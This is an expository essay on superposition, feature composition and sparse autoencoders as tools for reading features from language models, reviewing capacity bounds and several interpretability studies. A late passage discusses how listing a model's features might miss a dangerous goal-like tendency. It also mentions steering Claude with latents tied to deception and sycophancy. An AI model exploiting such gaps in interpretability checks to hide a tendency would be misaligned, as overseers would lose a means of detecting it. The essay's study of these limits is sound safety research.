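These theorems support Olah's main claims that a layer can hold fewer features when more of them have to combine, and that with k fixed the number of features can grow exponentially with m. Unlike the note, they also treat linear readout separately. The growth is still exponential in that case, but its rate depends on m/k<sup>2</sup> instead of m/k, so composition uses up capacity much faster when the next layer has to read the features directly.

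### Every combination or most combinations

The factor of k<sup>2</sup> arises because readout must work for every combination of active features, including one where all the interference has the same sign. Typical inputs are much easier to read because, if the directions are random, the k contributions to a reading have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving interference of about √(k/m). Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that for any given set of active features, random directions allow accurate linear readout with high probability once m is of order k log n.

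This bound includes its constants, so it can be used to calculate specific neuron counts. With no other noise, an error limit of ½ and a 1% chance of failure, a million features need about 1,500 neurons if ten are active and 15,300 if 100 are active. With 100 active, that is about 65 features per neuron, whereas the guarantee for every combination did not allow fewer neurons than features.

A later layer can also compute with features it reads this way. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a layer that has to detect every pair of active features, much as the extra "black circle" neuron does for one colour and one shape. Each pair needs its own output neuron, but all pairs share the same input. For random directions and random sets of k features, that input again needs on the order of k log n dimensions when k is small. Their formula for getting every output right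 with high probability gives about 1,400 dimensions for k = 10 and 20,600 for k = 100, though it is exact only in the limit of large k and n/k.

Whether it is enough for most combinations to be readable depends on what one wants from composition. Vompa observes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, and that this overlap helps readout. But representing "Christmas in July" requires the features to be readable in an unusual combination. Training on ordinary text puts little pressure on a network to keep rare combinations clear, and because the directions are learned, failures may be less evenly spread than the random model implies. The bound of Garg and colleagues applies to composition in the strict sense, where any k features may combine, while Vompa's applies to typical inputs.

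### Whether retrieval needs a nonlinearity

Olah says a layer can store exponentially many items in superposition, "although a non-linearity is required to retrieve them." This is true of exact retrieval, because with fewer neurons than features, at least one feature direction is a linear combination of the others, so no set of linear readouts can return every feature's exact value. But linear readouts can recover exponentially many features if few of them are active and a small error is acceptable.

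The apparent conflict with the toy models, in which the linear network never used superposition, comes from how each study measures error. Garg and colleagues limit the error in each reading, whereas the toy networks were trained on the total squared error over all n features. With random directions, each reading has a squared error of about k/m, so the total is about nk/m. If the active features have value 1, a network that reported zero for everything would have a total error of only k, which is smaller because n is larger than m. Shi and colleagues state the general limit: if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any linear readout leaves at least (n − m)/n of their variance unexplained, so it can do no better than keeping m features and dropping the rest.

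A ReLU with a negative bias, or a threshold, removes most of the small errors by setting weak readings to zero. That makes superposition worthwhile in training, but it doesn't change how many neurons are needed to guarantee that every combination is readable. To reduce that number from around k<sup>2</sup> to around k, a network would have to weigh the possible features against one another, as basis pursuit does. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative algorithms of this kind, so a language model could in principle hold features that no single linear readout can recover but several layers together can.

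## What the distinction means for extracting features from networks

Olah argues that the distinction between composition and superposition matters in practice because a person can study n independent features, but not the 2<sup>n</sup> patterns they can form. Superposition hides those features by making each neuron respond to several of them. Anyone who wants to understand the network must therefore first recover the features from its activations.

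A list of features is shorter than a list of items only if the network uses composition. In a dense code for unrelated items, only whole items have meaning, so the two lists would be equally long. Even with composition, the number of features, n, can be very large, since a layer can hold many more features than it has neurons. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a list of features also leaves out how the features are related.

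*Towards Monosemanticity*, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, including Olah, published in October 2023, put the argument into practice five months after the note. The researchers had first tried to train networks without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. To see why, suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next word, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each call for a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly in A but has to guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The ambiguous neuron gives the lower loss, so preventing superposition does not guarantee readable neurons. Bricken and colleagues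 therefore turned to extracting features after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector x as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …

Each d<sub>i</sub> is the direction of one latent, f<sub>i</sub> is how active that latent is, and b is a constant. An encoder computes every f<sub>i</sub> from x with a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU. A decoder then adds up the directions. Training adjusts both to minimize

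(squared reconstruction error) + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + …),

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

With more latents than neurons, many combinations of latents can produce the same x, and the penalty selects one with little total activity. Bricken and colleagues cite Olah's note on this point. They write that, as in compressed sensing, sparsity makes it possible to tell which combination of features produced a given activation vector.

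Sparse autoencoders use a deliberately weak decoding method. The encoder computes each latent separately, whereas basis pursuit weighs all the candidates against one another. A stronger method might recover features that the network itself can't access, but the encoder resembles one of the network's own layers. However, a sparse autoencoder could miss features that a deep network extracts over several layers.

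### From 512 neurons to a commercial model

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

One of the autoencoder's latents responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers note that languages are natural candidates for superposition because they rarely occur together, which fits Olah's account of features sharing neurons when their combinations are rare. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The autoencoder was not trained on the model's predictions, so this is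 independent evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

One author also rated latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable. To measure how much the latents left out, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and 94.5% with 131,072 latents. They advised considerable caution about these figures because each further gain may require many more latents.

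*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The paper based the method on the hypotheses that features are directions and that networks hold them in superposition. The decoder also uses composition, because it represents every activation vector as a sum of features.

The largest autoencoder in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to abstractions such as sarcasm or errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. But 65% of the 34 million latents never became active in a sample of ten million tokens,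 leaving about 12 million in use. In the autoencoder with one million latents, only 2% were inactive.

### When combinations replace components

The sparsity penalty can favour combinations of features over individual features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder can describe every object with six latents, one for each colour and shape, or with nine, one for each combination. The table assumes that the network represents colours and shapes in perpendicular directions and that each has a strength of 1 when present.

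| Latents stand for | Number of latents | Active per object | Total activity | Extra latents for a fourth colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Coloured shapes | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 3 |

An autoencoder can reconstruct the objects perfectly using either their separate properties or the nine combinations of those properties. The sparsity penalty is lower for the combinations, so the autoencoder learns a local code even though the network's code is compositional. This risk increases with the number of latents, because a small autoencoder doesn't have enough latents to represent each combination separately.

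This does happen with artificial data. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post on the same research, Bussmann, Pearce and Leask report that sufficiently wide autoencoders trained on toy models learn a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

Such a result isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose red and blue are opposite directions along one axis of a plane, and circle and square are opposite directions along the other. If an object's colour and shape always have the same strength, every object lies on one of the plane's diagonals. The data contain only four directions, one for each combination, and nothing in them shows that colour and shape are the true features. An autoencoder that finds "red circle" has arguably described the data correctly.

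If the two strengths instead vary independently, say uniformly between 0 and 1, colour and shape are separate quantities. Four latents along the diagonals still have a slightly lower average penalty than four along the axes, 0.94 compared with 1. The axes have the lower average penalty only if more than about 22% of inputs show only a colour or only a shape. Whether an autoencoder finds the components therefore depends partly on how often they occur alone.

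Adding more latents makes the problem worse. If every direction has length 1, the total activity can't be less than the length of the activation vector, and it reaches that minimum when every input has its own latent. In the example, the average penalty would fall to 0.77. So a large enough autoencoder could minimize its training objective by memorizing the data.

Bricken and colleagues found that latents became more specific as they trained larger autoencoders. In an autoencoder with 512 latents, one latent responded to all text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In one with 4,096, three latents responded to base64, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encoded ordinary text. One large autoencoder had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. They called this feature splitting and conjectured that an unlimited number of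 latents would reveal an ideal set of features.

A less hopeful explanation is that the penalty favors combinations, so the larger autoencoder may be merging separate features for "the" and "mathematical text". However, the network may also need to represent the combination itself, because "the" in a mathematical text makes words such as "denominator" more likely than either "the" or the context does alone. Finding a latent for a combination therefore doesn't show whether the combination comes from the penalty or from the network.

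### Splitting latents into smaller parts

Leask and colleagues tried to distinguish new information from recombined information by moving latents between autoencoders of different sizes, trained on the small language models GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding latents of this kind to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller autoencoder had missed some information altogether. Other latents in the larger autoencoder each resembled several in the smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

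They then trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents from a large autoencoder. The meta-SAE described each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German names and words, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. To test whether these lists were informative, the researchers gave another language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the original from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

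The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts listed for Einstein would fit any famous German scientist whose name begins with E, so whatever is specific to Einstein must be in the unexplained variance or in the exact proportions of the parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents can often be divided further and that no single size of autoencoder gives a complete list of indivisible features. They don't claim to have found the indivisible features. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size, which suggests that a smaller autoencoder can sometimes describe a network's components better than a larger one.

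Testing whether the parts can recombine comes closer to Olah's meaning of composition. Bussmann and colleagues tried this by editing GPT-2's knowledge of Tokyo, Paris and Cairo. The large autoencoder had one latent for Tokyo and another for Paris, so swapping them amounted to replacing one city with the other. By changing selected meta-latents instead, they found an edit that made the model associate Tokyo with French and the euro but still place it in Japan. This suggests that the "Tokyo" latent combined properties that the model can use separately. The test was informal and did not measure how the edit affected the model's performance elsewhere.

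### What a list of features could leave out

A perfect list of features would completely explain a network only if everything the network represents is a feature with its own direction. The successes of sparse autoencoders support the weaker claim that many features are directions. Olah's note describes possible formats for a representation, and only experiments can show which ones a network uses.

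One reason to doubt the stronger claim is that concepts may not have a natural smallest size. "Dog" could be a simple feature or a combination of what different breeds have in common, and a longer list that includes every breed doesn't settle which. Another reason is that some directions may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate such a latent would probably find it uninterpretable. Some representations also have a shape that a list of separate directions describes poorly. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of the days of the week form a circle.

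A more basic objection is that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may choose a move because it came out best in a search through thousands of positions. The program stores the choice but need not store the reason. Likewise, a network could behave as if it had a goal without having a feature for that goal. One proposed approach to AI safety is to list all of a model's features and check each for danger, but this might miss a dangerous tendency that has no feature of its own.

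The best reply is that researchers can change a model's behaviour by changing its latents. Bricken and colleagues made their model produce Arabic script by holding the Arabic latent at a high value, and Templeton and colleagues changed Claude's output with latents related to deception, sycophancy and bias. These experiments show that some features are real parts of the computation, but they give little evidence of how much of the computation such features cover. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete and say they lack rigorous ways to tell whether it captures what the model computes. The objection is therefore much stronger against a guarantee that a model contains nothing dangerous than against a search for particular dangerous features.

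### Recent tests of recovered features

If a network has one true set of features, repeated attempts to recover it should give similar results. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. A single run therefore can't provide the definitive list of features. Each autoencoder might have found a different part of a much larger set, or there might be many equally good ways to divide up the activations.

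Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested composition more directly. If latents stand for independent features, the latents for "shovel" should stay active when the shovel is yellow, and those for "yellow" should become active too. In artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders behaved this way. The set of latents active for two features together was close to the union of the sets active for each feature alone.

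They then gave language models 200 series of phrases, each starting with a noun alone and adding as many as five adjectives, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone switched off, and this share grew with the number of adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Some loss is consistent with composition. A latent for "noun directly after an article" should switch off when "a shovel" becomes "a yellow shovel". The model may also have finished using some of the features. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. By the layer where they were lost, most of these had readings on the noun close to zero rather than strongly negative, which suggests that they had faded rather than been actively suppressed.

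Bolik and colleagues considered two other explanations. Interference from the adjective could push a latent below its threshold, but they thought this was unlikely to explain losses of this size. A specific latent such as "yellow shovel" could also activate instead of the general one for "shovel", which would be another case of a combination replacing its components. Autoencoders designed to reduce this problem showed similar losses, so it is probably not the main cause. It is unclear whether the instability comes from the language models or from the autoencoders. Either way, someone who understands the latents for "yellow" and "shovel" separately can't reliably predict which latents a yellow shovel will activate. Composition was attractive for interpretability because it was supposed to make such predictions possible.

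Progress is also hard to measure, because nobody knows the true features of a trained language model. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests, and some of these are poor. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures.

More worryingly, Shi and colleagues describe in their survey how autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well on several common tests as fully trained ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had used a different control, training an autoencoder on their language model after shuffling its weights. They could make little sense of the latents it found, apart from those for single tokens. That control suggests that the structure of a trained model matters, but it doesn't show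 that an autoencoder has found the right directions within that model.

Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale. The lower end is the claim that the activations contain the feature, which a successful probe can support. The upper end is an explanation of the network's computation, which requires changing the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. A good description of a feature doesn't show whether the network uses it. The Arabic latent has stronger support than most because removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic.
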